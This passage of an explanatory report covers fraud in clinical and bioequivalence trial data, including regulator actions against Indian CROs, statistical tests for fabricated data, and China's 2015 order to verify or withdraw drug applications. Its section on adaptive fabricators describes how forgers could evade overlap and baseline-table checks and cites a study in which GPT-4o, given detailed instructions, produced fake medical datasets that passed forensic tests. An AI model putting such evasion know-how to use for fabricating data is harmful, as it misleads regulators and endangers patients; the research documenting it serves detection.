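The rule prevents companies from prolonging a review by repeatedly submitting new studies, but it can temporarily keep a properly tested drug off the market. The company can still use its late study to have the suspension lifted. A re-examination can succeed when the company's argument is about data the committee already has. In the Synchron case, companies persuaded the committee that an older study of the heart and kidney drug torasemide was sound despite a missing check on the laboratory's method, and eight products stayed on sale.

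Synapse had tested drugs for HIV and cancer, which some countries could not easily replace. A national authority that considers a medicine critical can postpone suspending it for up to two years after the Commission's decision, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse*. The company selling the medicine must submit new bioequivalence data within the first year. The Commission issued its decision on May 24, 2024, so a critical medicine without adequate data could stay on sale until May 2026.

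### The argument for rejecting all of a site's data

In the Synchron and Synapse cases, the EMA's committee refused to rely on any study from either CRO, including studies with no visible defect. It reasoned that each CRO's studies had all been run under the same managers and quality system. It could not identify a period when Synchron's data had been reliable. It also rejected studies in which Synapse had done only the clinical part or only the blood analysis.

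In both cases, the committee said it could not rule out serious violations "beyond reasonable doubt," and it counted that doubt against the data. It also held that no audit of unreliable data could settle the matter. Under the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, by contrast, an outside audit can help clear an applicant's existing data.

A CRO can fairly object that this leaves it no way to prove that an old study was honest. It is also hard on an applicant that chose the CRO in good faith. But an audit of the records may not reveal that volunteers took the wrong tablets, and the replacement study is relatively small. GVK BIO expected its customers to need 12 to 15 months to repeat their studies, a heavy burden for a company but far lighter than repeating a large trial in patients.

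### American and European responses

The FDA usually leaves an approved drug on the market while the company replaces the data. The agency's *Information Request*, a form letter to holders of new drug applications that relied on data from Synapse, required them to repeat both the clinical work and the blood analysis at a site with no unresolved data integrity problems that the FDA had made public. Each company had 30 days to send a plan or ask the FDA to withdraw the drug's approval. If it did neither, the agency could begin withdrawal itself.

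For an approved generic, the FDA also changes the drug's rating to BX. Doctors can still prescribe the drug, but pharmacists generally cannot substitute it automatically for the brand. Generics depend heavily on substitution, so a BX rating can cost a company most of its sales.

The EU, by contrast, suspends a medicine's authorization unless the company already has other data or a country declares the medicine critical. Suspension gives companies a stronger reason to finish a new study quickly and keeps patients from taking drugs of unproven equivalence. But it also forces many patients to switch products, and can cause a shortage if it is sudden. The FDA's approach disrupts treatment less, but patients may keep taking an untested product for longer.

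A study from another CRO is not always an acceptable replacement. After the Synchron findings, the company selling an amoxicillin product offered another CRO's study, which compared the product with the Australian brand. The company said the Australian and European brands had the same ingredients and dissolved similarly, but the committee rejected the study because the law requires a comparison with a brand authorized in the EU.

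The FDA and the EMA help each other, but slowly. The EMA acted on Panexcell well before the FDA, which issued its notice on September 16, 2021. The FDA acted on Synchron about eight months before the EMA, and the EMA acted on Synapse six months before the FDA. During these gaps, a study that one regulator had rejected could still support a drug in the other's market. In its most recent notice of this kind, in March 2025, the FDA rejected certain studies by Raptim Research, another Indian CRO.

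### What "no evidence of harm" means

When the EMA announced the GVK BIO and Synapse suspensions, it said there was no evidence that the affected medicines were harmful or ineffective. This was useful for patients to know, because suddenly stopping a heart or epilepsy drug may be more dangerous than staying on a slightly weak one. The lack of such evidence also suggests that the drugs were not causing obvious and unusual injuries, but it does not show that they were equivalent to the brand-name versions.

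As an FDA official conceded in the Ranbaxy case, a weak drug is hard to detect from reports of side effects. A doctor whose patient gets worse will usually blame the disease or a missed dose. Suppose a drug fails in 10% of patients, and a generic that delivers too little of it fails in 12%. Among 5,000 patients, the generic would fail in 600 instead of 500. If doctors report one failure in 100, regulators would receive six reports instead of five, a difference nobody would notice.

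In 2015 India's commerce ministry argued that most of the suspended drugs had been on the EU market for years without any adverse report from a member state, according to Business Standard. Companies made similar arguments about Synchron and Synapse. The EMA's committee answered that safety monitoring might not detect this kind of problem and could never replace a bioequivalence study. It therefore refused to accept the lack of reports as proof of equivalence, though the agency cited the same lack of reports to reassure patients. The two positions are compatible, but a patient who read only the announcement could easily have taken it as evidence that the drugs worked properly.

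New studies are a much better test, and some products passed them, including the sitagliptin tablets that Synapse had tested. Those results do not show how many of the other drugs were equivalent, because a company can give up the authorization if its new study fails, or may decide that studying a minor product is not worth the money. In the Synchron review, 19 companies sent the committee no data for some of their products.

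## Finding fabricated data by statistical analysis

The overlapping blood curves at Panexcell, Synchron and Synapse could be found in the submitted data by comparing volunteers. Statisticians have developed other tests for invented data, which look for patterns that real measurements rarely produce. These tests cost much less than inspections and can cover every site in a trial. However, they show only that data are unlikely, so someone still has to find out why.

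### Why invented data look different

Real measurements vary for many reasons. A patient's blood pressure changes during the day, the instrument adds some error, and some patients are unusual. People who make up readings tend to stay close to what seems normal, so their data include too few extreme values. Copying real readings avoids this problem but leaves repeated values, or even whole repeated records.

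People are also bad at choosing digits at random. If a clinic weighs 200 patients to the nearest 0.1 kg, about 20 of the weights should end in each digit. Someone inventing the weights may avoid round numbers and end only six of them in zero. If the weights were real, the chance of six or fewer ending in zero would be about 1 in 7,000, and the chance of any digit being that rare would be roughly 1 in 700.

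Many large collections of numbers follow Benford's law, in which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (Bradshaw and Payne, 2021) cautions that this pattern may not appear when the values fall within a narrow range. Adults' systolic blood pressure, for example, nearly always starts with a 1.

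Inventing several measurements that fit together is harder still. Bradshaw and Payne used genetic data from 100 tumors, in which the readings for two neighboring genes rose and fell together perfectly. When they made fake samples by choosing each gene's value separately, the relationship disappeared.

Some false figures are mathematically impossible. If the ages of 20 patients are recorded in whole years, they add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05 and a reported average of 43.27 cannot be right. This check, called the GRIM test, is one of several forensic methods listed in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

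| What the test examines | Main assumption | Honest cause of a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within and between patients | Sites measure similar patients in the same way | Unusually similar patients at one site |
| Matching records | Different people's readings differ by more than measurement error | A file copied twice by accident |
| Last digits | The last digit is too fine to follow any real pattern | Staff who round to 0 or 5 |
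| First digits (Benford's law) | Values range from very small to very large | Values with narrow limits |
| Correlations | The same relationships hold at every site | Different kinds of patients |
| Possible averages (GRIM) | Whole-number data and the correct number of patients | Missing values that the table does not mention |
| Balance between treatment groups | Independent variables and simple randomization | Related variables, or deliberate balancing |

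### Raptim's matching skin samples

Raptim Research, the Indian CRO whose studies the FDA rejected in March 2025, ran in vitro permeation tests, which measure how much of a drug applied to donated human skin passes through over time. Raptim divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, ten for the generic and ten for the brand, and got one concentration curve from each piece.

FDA inspectors visited Raptim in April 2023, but the agency found the matching curves afterward, when it analyzed the data. According to the letter FDA sent the firm on March 27, 2025, the matches appeared in two pairs of studies, each pair done for two different sponsors. In one pair, curves from eight donors were nearly identical to curves from eight other donors. The difference was under 20% at almost every time point, and often under 10%.

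Laboratories measure some samples twice to check that their method is reproducible. Under its own procedures, Raptim accepted the second result if it differed from the first by less than 20%. The curves from supposedly different donors were close enough to pass as repeat measurements of the same samples. It appeared to the FDA that Raptim had reused or reanalyzed samples whose results it already knew and recorded the data under another donor.

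Two curves can meet the 20% rule without coming from one sample, since two people's skin can behave alike. Chance matches also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Two hypothetical studies with 15 donors each, and 20 curves per donor, would give 90,000 pairs to compare. But chance matches should be scattered among the donors, whereas at Raptim several curves from one donor matched several from another.

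Raptim replied that well-controlled tests could produce similar curves and cited articles in support. The FDA answered that the articles compared averages of many curves, which vary less than single ones. It also pointed out that pieces of skin from the same donor had given quite different curves. If careful technique had produced the matches between donors, it should have made the curves from a single donor similar too.

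The firm also said it had found only 14 similar curves in one study, and that the product still passed without them. The FDA replied that leaving out suspect data did not explain how the data got there. As with Synapse, there could also have been false data that didn't match any other data.

Raptim's best evidence was an outside audit, which found "no evidence of sample reuse and reanalysis in any of the studies examined." The FDA said it would not expect a laboratory's records to show how someone falsified data. If an analyst measured an old sample again under a new donor's number, the instrument would store an ordinary record of a new measurement. The audit report also gave few details about what the auditor had examined.

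An innocent laboratory would find the FDA's reasoning hard to rebut, because clean records alone would not be enough. The agency allowed for a scientific explanation, but the one Raptim offered did not show why one donor's curves varied so much while curves from different donors matched.

The FDA rejected all of Raptim's in vitro data and told applicants to repeat the studies elsewhere. It was also concerned that frequent repeat analyses had allowed testing into compliance in the firm's studies in volunteers, but FDA (2025) said it would judge those studies case by case. Some applicants might only need to reanalyze the samples or justify the existing data.

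### Reversing the labels in one group

In Ren's case of two groups of volunteers, with Cmax ratios of 2.86 and 0.32, simple arithmetic can test for a suspected swap. If someone had switched the generic and brand labels throughout the second group, its true ratio would be 1/0.32, or about 3.13.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 as reported | Group 2 with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cmax, generic (ng/mL) | 1,342 | 465 | 1,094 |
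| Average Cmax, brand (ng/mL) | 416 | 1,094 | 465 |
| Cmax ratio | 2.86 | 0.32 | 3.13 |
| AUC ratio | 2.77 | 0.36 | 2.78 |

The ratios come from geometric means, so they differ somewhat from the ratios of the averages in the table. After the reversal, the two groups' Cmax ratios are within about 10% of each other and their AUC ratios are almost the same. Reversing the first group instead also makes the groups' ratios agree, at 0.35 and 0.32 for Cmax. It is impossible to tell from the figures which group had the wrong labels, but the generic would fail either way. Its peak was either about three times the brand's or about a third of it, and both are far outside the limits of 80% to 125%.

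The arithmetic is weak evidence of intent. In two groups of equal size, the opposite errors would nearly cancel and give an overall ratio of about 96%. With 30 people in one group and 56 in the other, the weighted ratio is about 69%, which still fails. Accidentally mixing up one group's labels would produce the same pattern as a clumsy fraud. The notebook of matching volunteers that inspectors found at the laboratory is better evidence of intent.

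Reviewers also had to consider whether the drug itself caused the pattern. As controls, they used applications for the same drug with studies from other sites, and did not see the pattern in them. Ren does not name the laboratory.

### Singling out one center in a stroke trial

In a large trial, statisticians can compare each center with all the others. The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) tested aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 patients at 60 centers between 1989 and 1995. One center enrolled 438 patients. Most were real people with the disease, but they never received the study drugs.

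de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalyzed the trial's database. The analyst knew that the trial contained fraud but not where it was or what form it took. The software ran 838 tests on each center and combined them into P, the probability of such an unusual result if only chance and ordinary differences between centers were at work. The inconsistency score is −log₁₀(P), so a P of 0.05 gives a score of 1.3, and each additional point means a P ten times smaller.

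The fraudulent center scored 4.14, which corresponds to a P value of 0.00007. Its patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little, both between patients and between visits. It had reported serious side effects but no minor ones. During the trial, investigators had confirmed the fraud from the center's blood samples, which were mixtures of blood from a few people.

The software flagged four other centers. One scored 5.0, higher than the fraudulent center, because its patients were older and sicker. The other three scored below 2. With 60 centers and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone should produce about three alarms, which is enough to explain the weaker ones.

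The researchers then repeated the analysis with less data to see how early it would have worked. It would have flagged the fraudulent center in May 1991, when a quarter of the center's data was available. The trial's own team began a detailed statistical assessment of the center in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. But the center scored only 1.73 and ranked fourth in May 1991, so a sponsor with few inspectors might have inspected other centers first.

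This was a retrospective test on one known fraud, so it does not show how often the software would miss a more skilled forger. The researchers also used cleaned data, and they acknowledge that ordinary errors could have partly hidden the fraud during the trial. Several of them worked for CluePoints, which develops statistical monitoring software. The result is more credible because another group found the same center using a simpler method and only the data from before treatment.

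The method assumes that most centers are sound. de Viron and colleagues warn that it may miss problems that affect more than 20% of the data, and they recommend it only for trials with at least five centers. It is therefore of little use for a typical bioequivalence study, in which one clinic treats all the volunteers. For these studies, reviewers have to compare volunteers with each other or compare the study with other studies.

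### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

Regulators often receive each patient's data, but journals usually see only summaries. John Carlisle, a British anesthesiologist, developed a method for checking a trial report's baseline table, which compares the groups' age, weight and other features before treatment. If researchers assigned patients at random, the differences between the groups should be about as large as chance would produce, whereas invented groups may be too similar.

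For each variable, the method uses the reported averages, spread and number of patients to calculate a probability, p, between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means the groups are surprisingly similar, and one near 1 means they are surprisingly different. Under proper randomization, all values of p are equally likely. The method then converts each p to a z-score, its position on the bell curve, and combines the k scores with Stouffer's formula:

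Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) ÷ √k

Suppose a trial reports seven variables, each with a p-value of 0.15 (a z-score of −1.04). None is remarkable alone, but together they give a Z of −2.74 and a combined p-value of 0.003, so groups this similar would occur by chance in only about three trials in 1,000.

In 2012 Carlisle reported that baseline data in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomization. Klang and Olsson (2026) report in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* that an investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers.

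*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) then applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance, 10% of trials would have a combined p within 0.05 of 0 or 1, but 15.2% of unretracted trials and 43% of retracted ones did. A much stricter threshold, 1 in 10,000, picked out 82 unretracted trials but only eight of the 72 retracted ones.

The difference between the groups suggests that the test detects something real, but the test cannot prove that a particular trial is false. Journals had retracted some trials for ethical failings rather than false data. Piraino (2017), in *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors*, adds that journals may retract too rarely, so many false papers could remain among the unretracted ones. Some of the 82 may therefore have been flagged correctly.

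Critics have objected most to the assumption that variables are independent. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so two groups with similar weights will probably have similar blood pressure too. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* raised this objection to a related analysis of 33 trials, but did not dispute the finding of fraud, which the trials' lead researcher had admitted. In the example of seven variables, a correlation of 0.4 between every pair would raise the combined p from 0.003 to about 0.07, which would raise little suspicion.

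Another objection concerns trial design. *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (Senn, 2017), a comment on Carlisle's work, opens with a passage in which the statistician R. A. Fisher distinguished the variation that researchers control through an experiment's design from the variation they leave to chance. If a trial deliberately balances its groups by age, the groups' ages should be more similar than simple randomization would make them. Carlisle himself listed such balancing, along with correlation and unintentional error, among the possible causes of his results.

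Klang and Olsson measured how much some of these explanations matter. Of 568 trials from many fields of medicine, 26.2% had an extreme combined p. Some researchers had probably confused the standard deviation, which describes how much patients vary, with the much smaller standard error, which describes the uncertainty of an average. Allowing for this mistake reduced the share to 20.6%. In a separate analysis, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all variables reduced it to 17.1%, and assuming 0.8 reduced it to 9.2%, about the share expected by chance.

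A correlation of 0.8 between every pair of variables is unrealistically high, so correlation probably does not explain all the extreme results. But most of the excess extreme results came from groups that were too different from each other. Faulty randomization or reporting errors could easily cause such differences, while someone inventing a convincing trial has little reason to make the groups unequal. The high share of extreme results is therefore poor evidence that a quarter of trials are fraudulent.

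Checks work better with the original patient data, which the journal *Anaesthesia* requests from some authors. Its editors found false data in 44% of 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. This figure does not apply to medicine as a whole, because the editors did not choose the trials at random. They routinely requested data for trials from the countries that submitted the most, as Bramley (2024) describes in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*.

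### Why most alarms can be false

When fraud is rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a trial's 500 centers are fraudulent. A test with 90% sensitivity detects 90% of the fraudulent centers, and one with 95% specificity correctly clears 95% of the honest ones. The expected numbers of alarms are

true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms: 495 × 0.05 = 24.75

The test would therefore flag about 29 centers, of which only four or five (about 15%) would be fraudulent. Detecting all five fraudulent centers would raise that share to only 17%, because the false alarms would remain. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about five and make nearly half of all alarms correct.

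Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, reviewed 30 reports on ways to choose trial sites for closer monitoring. In one experiment with simulated fraud, at best three of 11 alarms (27%) were correct. For most of the methods, there was little evidence about whether alarms reflected real problems, and the reviewers judged none reliable enough for wider use.

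The one prospective controlled study in the review also examined sites that statistical analysis had not flagged. Monitors found at least one major or critical problem at 37 of 42 flagged sites and 34 of 42 unflagged sites. Many of the problems concerned patients' consent, and excluding these made the difference clearer, with problems at 29 flagged sites and 19 unflagged ones. The problems were mostly breaches of trial rules and not necessarily fraud, but they show that a sponsor should not assume an unflagged site is sound.

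Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. Visiting 29 centers to find four or five frauds is reasonable, since it spares the sponsor 471 other visits. Rejecting data from all 29 would mostly punish honest doctors. An alarm is therefore a good reason for a for-cause inspection but not for a penalty. The FDA had much more than a single alarm against Raptim, including matches across several studies and the firm's failure to explain them.

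*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* makes a similar point about published trials. It responds to researchers who found no statistical sign of fraud in a set of spine surgery trials and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. It argues that only an investigation can establish why data are wrong, and that such statistical tests do not justify conclusions about whether fraud occurred.

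### Fabricators who adapt

These tests work best against people who do not know about them. A laboratory that knows the FDA looks for overlapping curves can copy a curve and then change each point by a random amount. The FDA asked Raptim to adopt measures for detecting such overlaps, which helps an honest laboratory find mistakes, but a dishonest one could use the same software to find which copies it needs to alter further.

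Carlisle's method has a similar weakness. A person inventing averages by hand may make the groups too similar, but a simple computer program can draw both groups from the same distribution, so their differences will be the size expected by chance.

Generative AI could let people without statistical training fabricate data. In November 2024 a team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent 12 datasets for fictional studies of eye treatments. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data failed 103 of 304 forensic tests, or 33.9%. The failures included names that did not match patients' sex, visits on weekends, and almost no correlation between measurements that should have been related.

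The researchers then built a customized version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these faults. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four passed the whole examination as authentic. The researchers knew which tests the data had to pass, which many forgers would not know. But GPT-4o is an old model, so these results may understate what a forger could do today.

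A fake dataset can also match real patients' averages without copying any of their records. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three language models summary statistics for 12 variables from hip-fracture patients, and each model generated 1,000 records. In one of the three datasets, the averages differed from the targets by about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers were studying legitimate uses of such data and warned that statistical similarity does not make data clinically valid.

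More sophisticated fabrication is not always harder to detect. Bradshaw and Payne made some fake samples by choosing values separately and others with a program that estimates missing data. The program's samples preserved the close relationship between neighboring genes, yet four of five machine-learning models identified every one. The same models did much worse on samples that mixed real values from different patients. Their accuracy was between 58% and 74%, while calling every sample real would have been 67% accurate. When they were given digit frequencies instead, the models were between 82% and 100% accurate across the experiments.

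This is encouraging, but the models were trained on examples of the same kind of fabrication they were tested on, and an investigator rarely has such examples. The data were also gene measurements, with more than 17,000 values per sample. A volunteer in a bioequivalence study may provide only a few dozen values, so a forger has far fewer to get right.

A forger who produces a convincing spreadsheet still needs instrument files, freezer logs, drug accounts and physical samples that agree with it. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article about materials science, recommends checking original data to catch AI-made fakes. It cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones, and experts were right only 40% to 51% of the time.

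Statistical tests are weakest when the measurements are real but the label is false, as when a laboratory secretly tests the brand drug against itself. The results will have natural variation, ordinary digit patterns and plausible correlations, so inspectors have a better chance of catching the fraud by testing the retained tablets.

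## China's 2015 order to verify or withdraw drug applications

An applicant can often find out where its own data are weak, and in 2015 China's drug regulator tried to make use of this. On July 22 the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA) ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending drug applications to check their clinical trials and then either stand by the data or withdraw. Within a year, companies had withdrawn 1,193 applications. These figures do not show that more than 80% of China's trial data were fabricated, although news reports interpreted them that way.

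The CFDA had another reason to want fewer applications. China had 18,597 pending applications in 2014, according to *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* (Huo, Ai and colleagues, 2021). In mid-2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, criticized the agency for slow reviews. The order was the agency's first response, according to Ropes & Gray's *China FDA Solicits Comments on Resolving the Backlog of Drug Applications* (2015).

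### The terms of the order

CFDA's *国家食品药品监督管理总局关于开展药物临床试验数据自查核查工作的公告* (2015), known in English as Announcement No. 117, gave applicants until August 25, just under five weeks, to submit a report on their own trials. They had to compare the trial database with the source records, explain any changes made after the database was locked, and check the audit trails on laboratory instruments. They also had to check that volunteers had taken part and review hospital computer records of their visits, medicines and tests. The company's legal representative had to sign a promise that everything was true.

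A company that found false or incomplete data could withdraw its application by the same date. If it did not withdraw and inspectors found its data were not authentic, the CFDA would accept no applications from it for three years. A hospital that falsified data would lose its accreditation to run drug trials. The CFDA also threatened to blacklist the companies, hospitals, CROs and individuals responsible.

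The CFDA could refuse an application without proving fraud if the company had not sent a report, could not trace its data to source records, or could not answer doubts about them.

For a later group of 14 applications, the CFDA promised not to hold applicants responsible if they withdrew before inspection, though it would publish their names, according to CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of the Registration Application of Self-examination and Inspection* (2017). The original order did not expressly promise that companies that withdrew would escape punishment.

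### Most withdrawals came after the deadline

Companies had withdrawn only 317 applications when the CFDA published its first count on August 28, 2015. They kept another 1,094 and submitted the required reports. The *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the agency's inspection center, CFDI, gives this and later counts.

At that point applicants had little idea how strict the inspections would be. According to *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion of the clinical* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2021), the CFDA had not inspected trials extensively before and had published no detailed standards. Inspections started in October. On November 10 the CFDA published its inspection criteria, and the next day it refused 11 applications from eight companies. Between November 26 and January 20 it announced 805 more withdrawals, over two and a half times the August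 number.

The CFDA kept accepting withdrawals after its own deadline. From March 2016, CFDI posted the names of drugs it was about to inspect and gave companies ten working days to withdraw their applications. Companies withdrew applications for 12 of the 37 drugs on the first three lists, after maintaining them for months under a general threat until a visit was imminent.

| Date | Stage | Applications |
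|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2015 | Covered by the order | 1,622 |
| August 28, 2015 | Company sent a report | 1,094 |
| August 28, 2015 | Withdrawn | 317 |
| August 28, 2015 | Company asked for an exemption or reduced trial requirements | 193 |
| August 28, 2015 | No report, or joint applicants disagreed | 18 |
| June 30, 2016 | Withdrawn, running total | 1,193 |
| September 30, 2016 | Verified by the CFDA, running total | 117 |
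| September 30, 2016 | Refused, out of the 117 | 30 |

The other 87 verified applications had not been refused, but they still needed a scientific review. Roughly 120 more were awaiting verification, minus any that companies had withdrawn over the summer.

### Where the 80% figure came from

The figure of more than 80% comes from a count of 1,184 applications withdrawn or refused by January 21, 2016. GaBI Online's *China's CFDA rejects more than 80% of drug applications* (2016), citing the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that these made up 73% of all the applications, or 81% after excluding 165 that did not need trials. The CFDA had announced only 24 refusals by that date, so about 98% of the 1,184 were withdrawals.

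The number spread abroad in September 2016. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Clinical Trials Data 80 Percent Fabricated* cited the newspaper *Economic Information Daily* for the claim in its headline. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Over 1,000 Chinese NDAs rejected* (2016) stated that 81% of the applications contained fraudulent data, but translated the Chinese report as saying "fabricated or incomplete."

In October a CFDA official called the 80% claim "not fact based," according to Fassbender (2016), in *CFDA*. By then the withdrawals had reached 83% of the 1,429 applications that needed trials. The official attributed them to trials that broke the rules of good clinical practice, data that were incomplete or untraceable, and data that were untrue. The official said the CFDA could not rule out deliberate fraud in some of the untrue data, but did not say how many applications had each problem.

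The official also pointed out that the 30 refusals were only about 2% of the total. This figure is no better as an estimate of fraud, because inspectors never checked most of the applications. The CFDA refused 26% of the 117 it did verify. The counts are consistent with anything from about 2% of the total being unreliable, if all the withdrawn applications had sound data, to about 86%, if none did.

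Another high figure in the same news coverage has a similar problem. Chinascope reports that research from 2013 found 85.7% of Chinese trial data "irregular" and only one-seventh of the organizations running trials free of problems. Since 85.7% is six-sevenths, it is probably the share of organizations with at least one irregularity, rather than the share of data, and those irregularities need not have been fraud.

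The withdrawals also do not represent all trials in China. The European Medicines Agency told Fassbender that it had coordinated 12 inspections of Chinese trials since 2000, only one of which produced critical findings. Those trials supported applications in Europe, so their sponsors may have been more careful than the typical applicant in China.

### What inspectors found

By the end of June 2016, inspectors had examined 68 applications, and the CFDA had refused 30. It refused 26 of the 35 applications inspected for bioequivalence studies but only 4 of the 33 inspected for larger trials in patients. One possible reason is that much of the evidence in a bioequivalence study is on laboratory computers, where an audit trail may preserve traces of tampering. The CFDA may also have started with the most suspicious studies.

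Some studies had compared the generic with itself, whereas Bolar and Vitarine had used the brand for both samples in the 1980s. CFDI also describes a laboratory that reported finishing its analysis in July 2010, though the factory certificate for its gas chromatograph was dated March 2011. At one hospital, an employee had signed temperature records from January 2008 but had not started work there until that August.

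Other laboratories had changed their computer clocks or saved several tests under one file name, so that each new result overwrote the last. In some studies the audit trail listed more tests than the study records did, a sign that laboratories had repeated tests until they got a passing result.

In the larger trials, staff had changed the records of patients' doses or symptoms so that the patients would qualify for the trial or the main analysis. Investigators had filled in diary cards that patients were supposed to complete. In one trial, nobody could trace any patient's lung function results, which were the main measure of whether the drug worked. Inspectors also found serious side effects that investigators had not reported properly.

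The number of verified applications rose from 68 to 117 over the summer, but the number of refusals stayed at 30. Perhaps most of the weak applications had already been withdrawn or refused, or the CFDA had not yet decided on the newer cases.

### Why a company with honest data might withdraw

A company had to weigh the value of an approval against the risk of a three-year ban. Suppose the approval is worth V, the ban would cost L, and p is the chance that inspectors find a serious problem. If withdrawing costs nothing further, the company does better to withdraw when

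p > V ÷ (V + L)

If a drug is worth 10 million yuan and a ban would cost the company 40 million, the company should withdraw its application when the risk of a ban is above 20%. If the drug is worth only 2 million, it should withdraw when the risk is above about 5%, even though the application would probably pass. A large company with many products has more to lose from a ban, so it should withdraw more readily than a small one with the same data.

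Companies could also fill the gaps in an application and resubmit it, according to The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016). This option made withdrawing even more attractive. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies may have withdrawn because they lacked confidence in their trials or wanted to avoid a greater risk.

Weak commercial prospects could also have led sponsors to withdraw applications, though there is no count of how often they did. Huo and colleagues studied a related decision, whether to abandon trials registered in China before April 2020. Sponsors cited business or strategy for 84 of 312 discontinued trials and breaches of good practice for only ten. Sponsors chose which reason to report, so the count for breaches may be too low.

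The order worked much faster than inspection could have. The CFDA verified 117 applications in about a year, and at that pace all 1,429 would have taken about 12 years. The first refusals made the threat believable, and the chance to withdraw gave companies an easy way to act on doubts that only they knew about.

But when a company withdrew an application before inspection, the CFDA lost a chance to learn whether staff at the hospital or CRO had invented data, and the same people might have worked on other applications. This mattered because a few sites did much of the work. Of the 82 institutions that ran bioequivalence or other early trials for the remaining applications, seven had each run more than 20. Separately, the CFDA ordered trial hospitals in September 2015 to check themselves, and by June 2016 it was investigating 11 institutions.

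A company that expected its falsified data to go undetected had little reason to withdraw its application. The order also covered only pending applications, so it gave companies no reason to reveal problems with drugs already on sale.

### Prison sentences for false trial data

The order did not make clear what counted as falsification or who would be held responsible for it. In August 2016 the CFDA proposed definitions and penalties, according to Ropes & Gray's *China FDA Clarifies Legal Consequences of Clinical Trial Data Inspections* (2016). The agency then confirmed in its *总局关于药物临床试验数据核查有关问题处理意见的公告* (2017) that applicants must supervise their trials and are legally responsible for the reliability of the data.

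Also in 2017, China's highest court and its top prosecuting body issued a joint interpretation of the criminal law. It applied an existing crime, knowingly providing false certification documents, to staff of trial hospitals, CROs and laboratories who deliberately supply false reports for drug applications. The lawyer Li Hongqi (2018), in *临床试验造假入刑解读*, lists the acts that could bring up to five years in prison and a fine:

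- deliberately using false trial drugs
- concealing serious side effects related to the trial drug
- deliberately destroying original data
- inventing volunteers, records or results in a way that affects the judgment of safety or effectiveness
- supplying false documents again after an earlier punishment for it

The interpretation took effect that September, according to an opinion article in BMJ. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, created a separate offense that covers submitting false data in a drug application if doing so could seriously endanger people's health.

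The CFDA could promise not to pursue companies that withdrew their applications, but it is less clear that this promise would protect a doctor or laboratory analyst from criminal prosecution.

### Trials after the order

The CFDA extended the same terms to new applications, including 82 in September 2016 (CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of Self-Examination and Inspection Situations* (2016)). In July 2017 it announced that 106 companies had withdrawn another 135 applications (CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of withdrawal registration applications for 135 drugs* (2017)). In October 2019 the CFDA's successor, the National Medical Products Administration, was still inviting companies to withdraw applications before verification (CCFDIE's *NMPA Issued the Announcement on Registration Application Situation and Self-Examination & Verification* (2019)).

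Companies also began to spend much more on trials. Chen and colleagues compared contracts at three hospitals in the three years before and after the order. For Chinese lung cancer trials with 18 to 20 visits, the average cost rose from about 26,300 to 48,900 yuan. Most of the increase paid for coordinators, who do routine work for the doctors running the trial. Sponsors also hired outside auditors, who typically visited a site in teams of five for two or three days.

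The study measured spending, not the accuracy of data. The researchers believe quality improved, but they warn that some coordinators were making medical assessments that doctors should have made. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also reports considerable progress but still places Chinese trials below the global average. Neither study separates the effect of the order from that of other reforms of the period.

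Factory inspections before approval allow a rough comparison between 2016 and 2017. In 2016, 34 of 42 passed, and untraceable or untrue data were still a prominent problem, according to CFDI's *2016年度药品检查报告* (2017). In 2017, 42 of 45 passed. The official report for that year, *2017年度药品检查报告*, no longer describes such data as a prominent problem, partly because most of these applications had already been through trial data verification. With so few inspections, chance could explain the higher pass rate.

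Foreign regulators' inspections of Chinese drug factories showed no such improvement. Nine companies failed in each year, about 11% of those inspected, mostly over data problems such as deleting results or repeating tests until a product passed. Chinese inspectors also found false records at factories. In 2017 they found that Hubei Kangyuan, a maker of traditional medicines, kept three sets of accounts. One was true, one understated production in case a product failed an official test, and one overstated production to explain the company's low prices.

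## Sanctions and whether they deter

Regulators and courts can respond to false drug data with penalties ranging from rejection of a study to a prison sentence. A penalty deters people only if they expect to bear it themselves, but much of the burden of these penalties falls on others.

### Who pays for each penalty

The FDA often starts with a regulatory letter, which describes a violation without committing the agency to further action, according to *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration*. The table lists the heavier sanctions from mildest to most severe, but the order is approximate because losing an approval can cost a company more than a fine.

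| Sanction | Who bears most of the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected data | Applicants that paid for the study | Raptim's skin tests |
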